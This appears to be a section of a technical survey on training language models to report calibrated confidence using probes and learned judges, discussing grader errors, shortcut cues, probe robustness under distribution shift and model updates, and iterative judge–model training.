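The answers should come from the model itself. Many public test sets supply ready-made right and wrong answers, which tend to differ in wording. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) used only the words of the answers to tell right from wrong on the popular HaluEval set, and got an AUROC of 0.98. On two sets of answers that models had written freely, the same method did no better than chance. A probe trained on HaluEval could therefore look excellent after learning only how its makers phrase wrong answers. On the freely written answers, the best probes reached 0.91 on one set, but none of the study's 22 methods got above 0.57 on the other.

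The best choice of probe can also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Xi and colleagues generated their training answers at a temperature of 1.5 but tested at 0.6. Because temperature changes the hidden states, they chose their probes again using high-temperature answers, and for one of their two models the best probe then read a different layer.

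Even answer keys contain mistakes. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, give the example of a test that asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The key accepts only physics, so the grader marks "mathematics" wrong, although Bernoulli worked in both fields. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven automatic graders with human marks on 450 answers. They found that a common score, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference, favored short answers. Graders built on language models agreed best with the human marks.

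A developer can check a grader by having a second grader re-mark a sample. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used a program to compare numerical answers to questions about company filings with a key, allowing for a 2% error and differences in units. A language model then re-marked 120 of the answers. It agreed with 90.0% of the program's passes and 93.3% of its fails, and Wang estimated that 4 to 6% of the labels were wrong.

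Agreement among the model's own answers is a poor substitute for a grader, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time it is asked. Wang had Qwen3-8B answer each question once and then eight more times. On 19% of the questions, all the answers agreed and were wrong. Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3-8B's errors on a set of mathematics problems with reasoning mode on and off. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it, although reasoning reduced the total number of errors.

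With a reliable grader, repeated answers do give more precise labels. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) cuts the model's reasoning off at several points, generates several endings from each point and uses the share that are right, Y, as the label. The probe's output C then has the loss

−[Y log C + (1 − Y) log(1 − C)]

which is lowest when C equals Y. If 20 of 50 endings give the right Suez date, the best output is 0.4. The price is 50 endings to generate and grade instead of one.

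### Fitting the judge and holding out data

The developer uses one part of the questions to fit the judge's weights, a second to choose settings such as which layer to read, and a third to test the finished judge. Related questions have to stay in the same part, and so do all the answers to one question. One of Wang's two datasets has 1,138 questions about only 278 documents, and a random split, which puts questions about the same document on both sides, raised the probe's AUROC by up to 0.03.

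Building a probe also means choosing which hidden states it reads. Xi and colleagues got the best results from layers 60 to 65% of the way through the network. Wang used a fixed layer two thirds of the way through and averaged its hidden states over the whole answer. Across three models and two datasets, this gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for probes that read the hidden state before the answer began. Since a probe on these models has about 4,000 weights and could fit chance patterns in the training data, both teams added a penalty for large weights.

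Wang also gave right and wrong answers equal total weight in the fitting. This is a common choice and does little harm to ranking, but it shifts the scores. If 70% of the answers are right, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets a score of 50%. A developer who wants to use the scores as confidence targets should leave out this weighting or rescale the scores afterwards.

The finished judge needs testing for calibration and discrimination, both overall and by topic, because a judge that does well on one subject can do poorly on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested how well models judge whether their own multiple-choice answers are correct. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.886 on science questions but only 0.667 on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. The small model TinyLlama had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, meaning it usually scored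 wrong answers above right ones.

### What the model learns from an imperfect judge

Suppose the judge simply passes or fails each answer. It passes wrong answers at rate a and fails right ones at rate b. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, it can pass in two ways. It can be right and escape a mistaken fail, with probability p(1 − b), or it can be wrong and get a mistaken pass, with probability (1 − p)a. Adding these gives the chance of a pass:

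p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

A model rewarded with a Brier score against the judge's verdicts does best by stating this figure instead of p. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.05, it would state true chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 as 0.87, 0.55 and 0.15. It would overstate chances below 0.75 and understate those above.

The same formula applies one step earlier, when the judge learns from a faulty grader. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves it for any classifier's training labels. If the grader passes 15% of wrong answers, a judge that fits the grader's marks perfectly will give a score of 0.15 to an answer that is certainly wrong. Because the formula describes pass/fail marks, a developer should not use a judge's average score on wrong answers as the value of *a* in the formula. Even a perfectly calibrated judge gives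 wrong answers an average score above zero, because it can't tell which of its uncertain cases will turn out wrong.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders and found large differences in how often they pass wrong answers and how often they fail right ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program passed no wrong answers but failed 10.4% of right ones. A language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones. The table shows the confidence a model would learn to state if it were trained on each grader's verdicts.

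| True chance of being right | a = 0.15, b = 0.05 | Rule-based program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.34 |

The program makes the model underconfident. The language model keeps all reports between 0.34 and 0.84, so even a hopeless answer gets a confidence of about one in three.

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, a higher true chance still produces a higher report. The errors then harm calibration but leave the ranking as it was. If the two rates are equal, every report also stays on the correct side of 50%, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows. A developer who knows both rates can undo the distortion by turning the formula round:

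p = (report − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the first example, a report of 0.87 goes back to 0.72/0.80, or 0.9.

### When the errors depend on the topic

All this assumes that the judge's error rate depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on topic, wording or difficulty. Real graders often break this assumption. Gupta and Joshi describe one that marked as wrong 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

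Suppose the judge has a = 0.15 on most topics but a = 0.6 on the history of engineering, where it mistakes familiar dates for correct ones. If an answer about a canal has a true chance of 0.2, the model learns to report

0.6 + (1 − 0.6 − 0.05) × 0.2 = 0.67

On other topics, the same true chance would give a report of 0.31. The ranking now fails as well, because the canal answer gets a higher report than an answer on another topic that has a true chance of 0.6 and a report of 0.63. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking can stay correct under some errors that vary from case to case, such as errors that are most common where the true chance is near 50%. Errors tied to a topic may not meet the conditions of that proof.

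The problem barely changes the overall figures. If this topic makes up 5% of the data, the average gap between reports and true chances rises by 0.05 × (0.67 − 0.31), or about 0.02. A developer could easily mistake that for random variation, while users who ask about canals get 67% confidence for answers that are right 20% of the time.

Finding such a topic doesn't take many labels. If a person checks 50 wrong answers from it and the judge has passed 30 of them, the estimate of a is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.07, well above 0.15. But the checker has to be independent of the grader. If the judge learned its mistake from the grader, the grader also passes 67% of these canal answers, so the judge's 0.67 looks perfectly calibrated on held-out data marked by the grader. Adding more language models as graders may not help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite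 a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Other things a judge can measure

Any property that correlates with the grader's marks, including answer length, can raise a judge's measured performance. Santilli and colleagues prove that random grading errors, unrelated to the judge's scores, pull its measured AUROC towards 0.5 but do not favor one judge over another. When the judge and the grader share a bias, the measured AUROC is systematically wrong. In their tests, answer length was a competitive predictor of word-overlap graders' marks but among the worst predictors of language-model graders' marks, because it had mostly been predicting the word-overlap graders' mistakes.

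Length can also be a real sign that an answer is wrong. Althoubi graded answers by exact match, which ignores length, and length still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.965 in one case. A model may write more when a problem is hard for it. A judge that relies on length would be useful in such cases, but it wouldn't need access to the model's hidden states.

A judge can also tell a lot from the question about whether the answer is likely to be correct. A model may know more about science than about history, and yes/no questions are easier to get right by luck. In one of Seo and colleagues' test sets, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions but only 40% of those that asked for a number. Because the answer key in the Bernoulli example is incomplete, the grader often marks correct answers wrong when the question is about a person's field of work, so a judge can score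 well by giving low scores to all answers to such questions.

Seo and colleagues measured how well a judge could do with these cues alone. They gave only the questions to sBERT, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers summarizing its meaning, and trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, this judge reached an AUROC of 0.826, while a probe on Llama's own hidden states reached 0.888. The judge therefore achieved 84% of the probe's lead over chance without seeing Llama's hidden states or answers. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe's AUROC was only 0.029 higher than the judge's.

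They then divided ParaRel so that the topics in the test set did not appear in training. The question-only judge fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. Much of the probe's original accuracy had come from learning which topics Llama was bad at. The probe still scored well above the question-only judge, so it had also picked up information that sBERT could not get from the questions.

That difference is only a rough measure of the model's self-knowledge. sBERT has only 22.7 million parameters, and a larger outside model might recognize obscure questions more reliably. A judge trained on many models' records would be an even stronger baseline. The two sources of information can also overlap, and then subtracting one AUROC from the other does not isolate the contribution of either.

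Other work also suggests that surface cues explain much, but not all, of a probe's accuracy. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted how often models would solve problems from school mathematics competitions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe that read the hidden state before the answer gave predictions with a rank correlation of 0.64 to the true success rate. The correlation was 0.47 for a simple model of the words in the question and 0.27 for the question's length. On programming problems, the words alone came closer to the probe's accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.90 for a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

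Lugoloobi and colleagues also had difficulty ratings based on human students' results. Probes predicted these ratings, with a correlation of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, better than they predicted the model's own success. A judge may therefore learn what people find hard where this correlates with what the model finds hard. But on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so the probe was not just measuring human difficulty.

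In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on trivia questions, and read before the model answered, also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions. They take this as evidence of a signal deeper than the quirks of one dataset. The result does count against cues specific to one test, such as the Bernoulli key. But a more general cue, such as how obscure a question's subject is, could transfer to other datasets just as well.

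### Testing with a judge that sees only the question

To check any judge this way, a developer can train a second judge on the same questions and marks, giving it only the text of each question. The second judge should not receive the model's hidden states, even those from before the answer, because they may contain information about the model. The developer then compares the two judges on held-out questions, once on topics from the training data and once on topics that were not in it. If the main judge is hardly better than the second, its scores mostly reflect the question.

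Wang trained a probe on the hidden states of a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-8B. It still reached an AUROC of 0.625, because even an untrained network's hidden states carry some information about the words it reads. With the right/wrong labels shuffled, the AUROC was about 0.5, as expected if no information leaks from the training data into the test data. A probe's score of 0.77 on such data is therefore better compared with 0.625 than with 0.5.

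Comparing several answers to the same question is a stricter test of a judge. A question-only judge has to give "1859" and "1869" the same score, so its AUROC among answers to one question is exactly 0.5. Xi and colleagues measured this within-question AUROC for their probes at 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, so the probes responded to something besides the question, but only weakly. On every dataset, the within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the overall AUROC, and the probes were no better at identifying correct answers than a count of how often the model gave each answer.

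The team therefore tried a variant of their method that averaged the probe's scores over 20 answers to each question and used the average as the confidence target for all 20. ECE on unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.113 to 0.099. This slight improvement in calibration makes sense if the differences in score between answers to the same question were mostly noise. With this target, the model learned to report how well it does on a question rather than whether a particular answer is right.

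### Why the targets need variety

Accurate targets can still fail to teach the model anything if they are nearly all the same. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the preregistered study of Gemma 3 4B, had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Despite the title, the targets measured accuracy: 5% if none of the ten answers were right and 95% if all were, with steps in between. The model got 963 questions right every time and 729 wrong every time, so most targets were either 5% or 95%.

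The researcher planned to keep only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. This filter removed 893 questions, including those with a target of 5%. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model could fit them well by always stating 95%. After training, it stated near-maximum confidence on 98.4% of test questions, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. The experiment ended as a failure under the preregistered rules.

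The researcher restored the 893 questions, including those with wrong answers, and trained the model again. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now almost always gave its confidence as either 95% or 5%. Of the answers at 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those at 5%, 22.3% were right. It had learned to separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but both confidence figures were about 17 or 18 percentage points too extreme. The filter had not protected accuracy either, which fell from 57.2% to 49.6% with it and to 49.7% without it. All these results come from one model and one random seed.

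A shuffled-target control helps explain the improvement. The researcher trained another copy of the model on the same questions, answers and confidence figures, but randomly reassigned the figures among the questions, so a question the model always got wrong might have a target of 95%. This copy practiced the same format with the same variety of figures. It fitted its training data about as well as the other copy, so it had memorized the arbitrary figures, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501. The improvement must therefore have come from the link between the questions and their real targets, not from learning the format or using a wider range of figures.

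The control doesn't show what kind of link the model learned. Shuffling separates the targets from each question's topic as well as from the model's knowledge, so a model that had learned only which topics it is bad at would also beat the shuffled copy. A developer could test for this by shuffling the targets only among questions on the same topic. The topic would then still predict the target, and any remaining advantage for the real targets would have to come from something more specific than the topic.

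Memorization may also explain why a judge's scores can be better training targets than graded results. Xi and colleagues trained one copy of a model on their probe's scores and another on the fraction of sampled answers to each question that were correct. The fractions estimated accuracy better, but the copy trained on the probe's scores was better calibrated. Their explanation is that the probe's scores contain only information that can be read from the hidden state, and the model can learn to report that information. The fractions also vary in ways the hidden state does not capture, and the model can only memorize that variation.

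## Checking the judge on unfamiliar questions and on a changed model

A judge that does well on held-out questions can still fail in use if the cases differ from its training data. The questions may cover a new subject, as when a judge trained on trivia scores answers about tax law. The answers may take a new form, such as a long paragraph or a computer program instead of a date. The model may also have been fine-tuned since the judge was trained, which changes the weights that produce its hidden states and answers.

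Any judge can be less reliable on new questions and new forms of answer. A changed model is a particular problem for this method, because training the model to report its confidence changes the model that supplied the judge's training data. Suppose a probe gives the Suez answer, "1859", a score of 0.4 while the model states 95% confidence. After training, the model states 40%, but its hidden state for that answer has also changed. The same probe might now give 0.2 or 0.6 for the same wrong answer.

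### New questions and new kinds of answer

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to measure how quickly they fail as the test data become less like the training data. Three of the six test datasets have answers averaging about two words. Answers in the other three average about 38 words and either respond to medical research questions or summarize news articles.

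For each test dataset, they trained probes on several collections of 1,800 examples. One collection came from the dataset's own training questions. Another, called leave-one-out, took 200 examples from each of nine other datasets. In the different-task collections, probes were trained only on summaries if they would be tested on answers to questions, and vice versa.

The main grader was AlignScore, a small language model that estimates how well an answer agrees with a reference answer. Its marks show degrees of agreement rather than just right or wrong, so the team measured discrimination with a prediction-rejection ratio instead of AUROC. They computed it by discarding answers in order, starting with those the judge scored lowest, and tracking the average mark of those that remained. The ratio is 1 for the best possible order, 0 for a random order and negative for an order worse than random.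 The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B for one of the best probes, a small neural network that reads a middle layer.

| What the probe learned from | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
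| No training (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe lost about a quarter of its score under leave-one-out training and almost half when trained on several datasets from a different task. On long answers, it lost nearly all of its score. The differences among the lower scores mean little, because repeated runs of the different-task test on a single dataset had a standard deviation of 0.10.

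The last row shows a score that needs no judge, the probability the model assigned to the answer it wrote. On short answers, only one of the eleven trained methods beat this score on any unfamiliar data, and it did so by 0.02 on one of the two models. The score was also useless on long answers, but a developer who expects mostly new questions with short answers may do better with it than with a probe.

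Some design choices affected a probe's score much more on new questions than on familiar ones. Averaged over two models and three datasets, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and one on the last layer scored 0.52. When trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer, instead of reading only the last word position, changed the score by 0.01 on familiar data and by 0.16 on a different task. A developer who chooses a probe by its performance on familiar questions would miss both effects.

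The study doesn't show how much of the loss comes from new questions and how much from new kinds of answer because, as Stacey and colleagues acknowledge, changing the task usually changes the subject, difficulty and answer length at once.

### Why the information survives but the probe fails

A probe can fail on new data even if the hidden states still carry information about correctness. For example, a hidden state might have only two numbers, x and y. On trivia, right answers tend to have a high x, and y is random. On medical questions, x and y swap roles. A probe trained on trivia puts all its weight on x, so it ranks medical answers at random. A probe trained on medical questions would put its weight on y and do well.

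Stacey and colleagues found this pattern in the medical research questions. They reduced Llama's hidden states to the two dimensions that best predicted the grader's marks. When they chose the dimensions using the nine other datasets, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the marks on those datasets but −0.07 on the medical questions. When they chose the dimensions using medical questions, the correlation on new medical questions was 0.35. The hidden states therefore did contain information about correctness on the medical questions, but not in the dimensions chosen using the other datasets.

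This is more hopeful than a loss of information would be, because the developer can fit a new probe. But fitting one requires labelled answers of the new kind, and a collection of many other datasets can't replace them.

### The grader affects the result

Some of the apparent failure on long answers came from the grader. On the medical research questions, probes trained on AlignScore's marks scored 0.39 on familiar data and 0.04 under leave-one-out training. When GPT-5 supplied the marks for both training and testing, the scores were 0.69 and 0.31. A probe trained on GPT-5's marks but tested against AlignScore's scored −0.08, slightly worse than chance, even on familiar questions, so the two graders were measuring different things.

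One possible reason is that the probe may have learned to detect explanations. Llama sometimes replied with a bare yes or no and sometimes added an explanation, and the bare replies had low AlignScore marks. On short answers, where graders have less to disagree about, the probe's losses were similar under three simple graders and somewhat smaller under GPT-5. A developer who sees a judge fail on long answers should check a sample of the marks by hand before attributing the failure to the judge.

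### When only the numbers go wrong

A judge can also keep its ranking and lose its calibration, simply because the share of right answers changes. Suppose right answers look the same to the judge on the old and new questions, and so do wrong ones, but the new questions are harder. The correct score then follows from the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

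new odds = old odds × (new share right / new share wrong) ÷ (old share right / old share wrong)

Two code benchmarks show how large the effect can be. The open model gpt-oss-20b solved 80.4% of its attempts (odds of 4.10) on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and 45.8% (odds of 0.845) on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. If a judge is calibrated on LiveCodeBench, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 that the answer is right. On BigCodeBench, the odds for the same score become 4 × 0.845 ÷ 4.10 = 0.82, a 45% chance. AUROC would not change, because the adjustment lowers every score but keeps them in the same order. A developer who checks only AUROC on new questions would therefore train the model to state 80% for answers that are right less than half the time.

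### From one programming language to another

Those benchmarks come from *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* by Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), who tested which estimates of correctness still work when the benchmark or programming language changes. They had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then say whether each program was correct with a single "Yes" or "No". They labelled each program as correct or incorrect by running it against tests.

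They predicted both program correctness, which is whether the program passes its tests, and verdict correctness, which is whether the model's "Yes" or "No" is true. If a model writes a faulty program and then says "No", the program is wrong but the verdict is right. The verdict is a self-report, so a judge of verdict correctness estimates whether a self-report can be trusted.

The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder. The probe is linear and uses the hidden state just before the verdict. The model's own probability is the one it assigned to "Yes" for the program, or to whichever verdict it gave.

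| Training data → test data | Program: probe | Program: model's probability | Verdict: probe | Verdict: model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.878 | 0.759 | 0.761 | 0.644 |
| Another language | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| LiveCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.699 | 0.672 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| BigCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.555 |

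On a new language, the probe's score fell by about 0.09 on both targets, and the probe lost most of its lead over the model's own probability. On gpt-oss, its score for program correctness fell from 0.859 to 0.693, about the same as the 0.691 for the model's probability.

Comparing a transferred judge with one trained on the new data shows how much of a drop in score comes from poor transfer and how much from a harder dataset. For program correctness, the probe's score fell from 0.844 to 0.656 on BigCodeBench, but a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.688, so most of the fall reflects a harder dataset. For the verdict, the transfer failed. The transferred probe scored 0.480, which is below chance, while the probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.639.

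Campos and colleagues also searched for a small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, so that copying it from one program's run into another's would make the second run give the first run's verdict. When the language changed, a probe that read only this part scored 0.728 on Qwen3-Coder, against 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Reading only this part did not help on gpt-oss. In some of that model's layers, copying the part changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but the part predicted whether the verdict was right little better than chance.

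Much of what transferred was knowledge of which problems are hard. On Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read the hidden state before the model had written any code predicted program correctness with an AUROC of 0.891, as well as a probe with access to the finished program. When the task was to tell correct from incorrect programs for the same problem in a new language, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64. A model trained on such scores could learn to warn users that a problem is difficult, which would help them decide what to test, but it would be much less able to identify which of its attempts had failed.

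### When training changes the model

Training can change a model's answers as well as its hidden states. In the Gemma study, fine-tuning on confidence figures lowered accuracy, so a judge calibrated on the old answers would probably have been overconfident about the new ones.

How much a change in the model matters depends on when the developer uses the judge. In a single round of supervised fine-tuning, the judge scores all the answers before the model changes, so the targets are unaffected. The problem appears if the developer uses the same judge again to monitor the trained model, test it or prepare a second round. In reinforcement learning, it can appear during training, because the judge keeps scoring new answers as the model changes with every update. Changes in hidden states don't directly affect a judge that reads only text, and some developers train such judges on many models' answers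 so that they work on other models. Even so, these judges still have to score new kinds of answers.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes that detect things like harmful requests and private information still work after the model they read is updated. Duan applied twelve kinds of update to two open models and left the probes unchanged. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, only about 2% of the probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the method used in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, 43% lost that much, and 14% fell below 0.70.

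The damage varied widely by subject. Across all updates, 57% of tests of private-information probes showed a large drop, compared with 8% of tests of refusal probes. Duan did not test judges of correctness, so these rates show only that a developer cannot assume a probe still works after an update.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that the information had moved instead of disappearing. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, records both sets of hidden states, and fits a map A that turns the new states into the old ones. The old probe then reads the mapped state:

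score = probe(A × new hidden state)

Realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the same success in nine cases of continued training, but notes that realignment corrects only how the probe reads the model. Without new labels, the repaired probe won't reveal whether the model has lost the right information or its answers have become less accurate.

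Reinforcement learning may do more lasting damage to a probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed an open model as it learned to write code. Their probe read which task the prompt had assigned to which name, not whether an answer was correct. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss could mean that the model had lost some of this information or that the information had become harder for a linear probe to read.

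A probe can keep working after its model changes. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe fitted early in a model's initial training still had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 at much later stages. Where a probe reads also matters. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that detect who wrote a text transferred well between a base model and its fine-tuned version when they read the hidden states over the text itself. At the last position, where the answer forms, fine-tuning made the information harder to read in four of six model families. Xi and colleagues' judge reads the position just before the final answer, so developers using a similar judge have particular reason to check it after training.

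### Training the judge and the model in turn

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, update the judge as the model changes. Their method, iterative policy-estimator training, alternates between training the model that answers (the policy) and training the judge (the estimator).

The judge is a second language model with the same architecture as the first. Its input is the question and the full response. A linear layer turns its final hidden state into a score s. Training adjusts all the judge's weights to minimize (s − z)², where the grader's mark z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

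Training the judge for too long made it worse on questions it had not trained on. As training continued, its Brier score kept improving on its HotpotQA training examples, but on held-out HotpotQA questions the score improved and then worsened. On other datasets it worsened from a best of 0.184 to 0.258, which is worse than scoring every answer at 50%. The judge had learned details of its training examples that did not apply elsewhere, so Xu and colleagues limited it to a short, fixed amount of training.

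On HotpotQA, this judge did better than RLCR, which rewards the model for stating confidence that matches the grader's marks. The judge had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.596 for RLCR, and a Brier score of 0.195, compared with 0.244 (lower is better).

This contradicts earlier papers that favored stated confidence. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR ranked answers better than a separate judge, especially on unfamiliar datasets. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also reported better discrimination and generalization from trained stated confidence. The table compares Damani and colleagues' AUROCs with the new ones.

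| Test data | Damani and colleagues: judge | Damani and colleagues: RLCR | Xu and colleagues: judge | Xu and colleagues: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar datasets | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier judges were trained for too long. Their experiment shows that overtraining can ruin a judge, especially on unfamiliar data, but they did not retrain the earlier judges to check whether it had. Overtraining the judge also can't explain why RLCR's own AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.09 lower in Xu and colleagues' tests than in Damani and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, while Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, and RLCR depends heavily on how widely the starting model already varies its stated confidence.

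The new results are also mixed. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mathematics and tested on other kinds of question, the judge and RLCR both had an AUROC of 0.616, and RLCR had the better Brier score. Each side in the dispute also tested its own method against a rival's. The safest conclusion is that a judge needs a proper stopping rule before anyone compares it with stated confidence, and that a judge with such a rule is often better.

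Xu and colleagues attribute the judge's success to information in hidden states that is not expressed in words. These are the judge's hidden states, and the judge has read only the question and the response, so its success is not evidence that the answering model has privileged access to its own reliability.

The full method begins by training the model for correctness alone and fitting the judge to its graded answers. It then repeats two steps:

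1. The developer freezes the judge and trains the model with reinforcement learning. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the reward is z − (s − z)².
2. The developer freezes the model, collects and grades new answers, and updates the judge on them.

The reward has the same form as RLCR's, but uses the judge's score instead of the model's stated confidence. For the wrong Suez date with a score of 0.4, the reward is 0 − 0.4² = −0.16. The model has no stated confidence to adjust, but it can improve the reward by giving the right answer or writing reasoning that makes the mistake easier to see. If the response showed that the model was guessing between the date digging began and the date the canal opened, and the score fell to 0.1, the reward would rise to −0.01.

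On HotpotQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.800 and improved the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.184. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.2% to 63.3%. On unfamiliar datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.724 to 0.738 and the Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.170. Calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell from 0.087 to 0.055 when the model trained against the frozen judge, but rose to 0.107 after the judge's next update. Refitting a judge can improve its ranking while worsening its calibration, so the developer has to test both after each refit.

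Updating the model and judge together worked less well than alternating. On HotpotQA, joint training gave 60.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.773, probably because the judge was learning from a model that kept changing, while the model was learning from a judge that had not caught up. Switching twice as often, with the same total amount of training, did not consistently help. A third round barely raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data, left it unchanged on familiar data and slightly worsened both Brier scores.

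This method changes the model's answers so that a judge can score them more accurately, but it does not train the model's self-reports. The confidence a user sees comes from the judge, so the judge has to keep running alongside the model. A developer who wants the model itself to state that confidence would still have to fine-tune it on the final judge's scores, which would change the model again.

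### Errors that outlast the judge

A faulty judge does more harm in training than in monitoring. The judge in the canal example gives answers a score of 0.67, although only 20% of them are right. If it only monitors the model, it gives misleading scores on canal questions until someone notices. The developer can then replace the judge to get better scores on later questions.

If the developer has trained the model on those scores, the model itself now reports 67% confidence on questions about canals. Removing the judge doesn't fix this, because the error is in the model's weights. The developer has to build a better judge, score the answers again and retrain the model, and any copies of the weights that people have already downloaded will still have the error. The error may also spread to questions about bridges and tunnels that the judge never scored. A monitor can be set up to give no score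 on an unfamiliar question, but a model trained to state a confidence will usually state one anyway.

This argument rests on how fine-tuning works, and it would be simple to test directly. A developer could give a judge a known error on one topic, train a model on the judge's scores, then remove the judge and measure the model's reports on that topic and related ones.

Random errors are probably less dangerous than systematic ones. In the Gemma study, for example, the model trained on shuffled targets learned no ranking that carried over to new questions. But a model can learn an error tied to a topic and repeat it on new questions about that topic.

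Supervised fine-tuning does have one advantage over monitoring. The developer can check the scores before any of them takes effect, whereas a monitor has to score whatever users ask.

### A checking routine

Before training, the developer should identify the topics and forms of answer the model will handle in use. The developer should then hold out whole topics and at least one whole dataset, and include long answers if users will ask for them. For each group, the developer should compare the judge with the model's own answer probability and, where there are enough labels, with a judge trained on that group. The first comparison shows whether the judge is worth using on that group, and the second shows how much of a poor result comes from using a judge that was trained on other data. About 100 independently graded answers per group are enough to estimate the share of right answers with a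 standard error of at most five percentage points.

The developer should repeat the test on each new version of the model that the judge will score, using new answers from that version because the old ones no longer show what the model does. If the judge is a probe and has become worse, the developer can first try realigning it, which takes little effort. If that fails, the developer can refit the judge on newly graded answers. A judge that still does poorly may depend on information that the model no longer carries in a usable form.

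The new labels must come from the grader, not the judge itself. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied models that make images and score their own results. As the image model trained, a frozen scorer's rank correlation with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. When the researchers refreshed the scorer using its own labels, each refresh helped less than the last, and the best correlation fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

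As the model improves, it may give too few wrong answers to refit the judge on. *ActProbe* (2026), which trains robots with the help of a failure detector, retrains the detector at every step and always includes 200 older runs so that the training data contains enough failures. Reusing older answers could also help a judge that reads text, but a probe would first need the current model to be run on those answers to get its hidden states.

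If the ranking survives but the numbers are off, a small labelled sample can correct them. The usual correction turns each score s into

p = σ(a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)))

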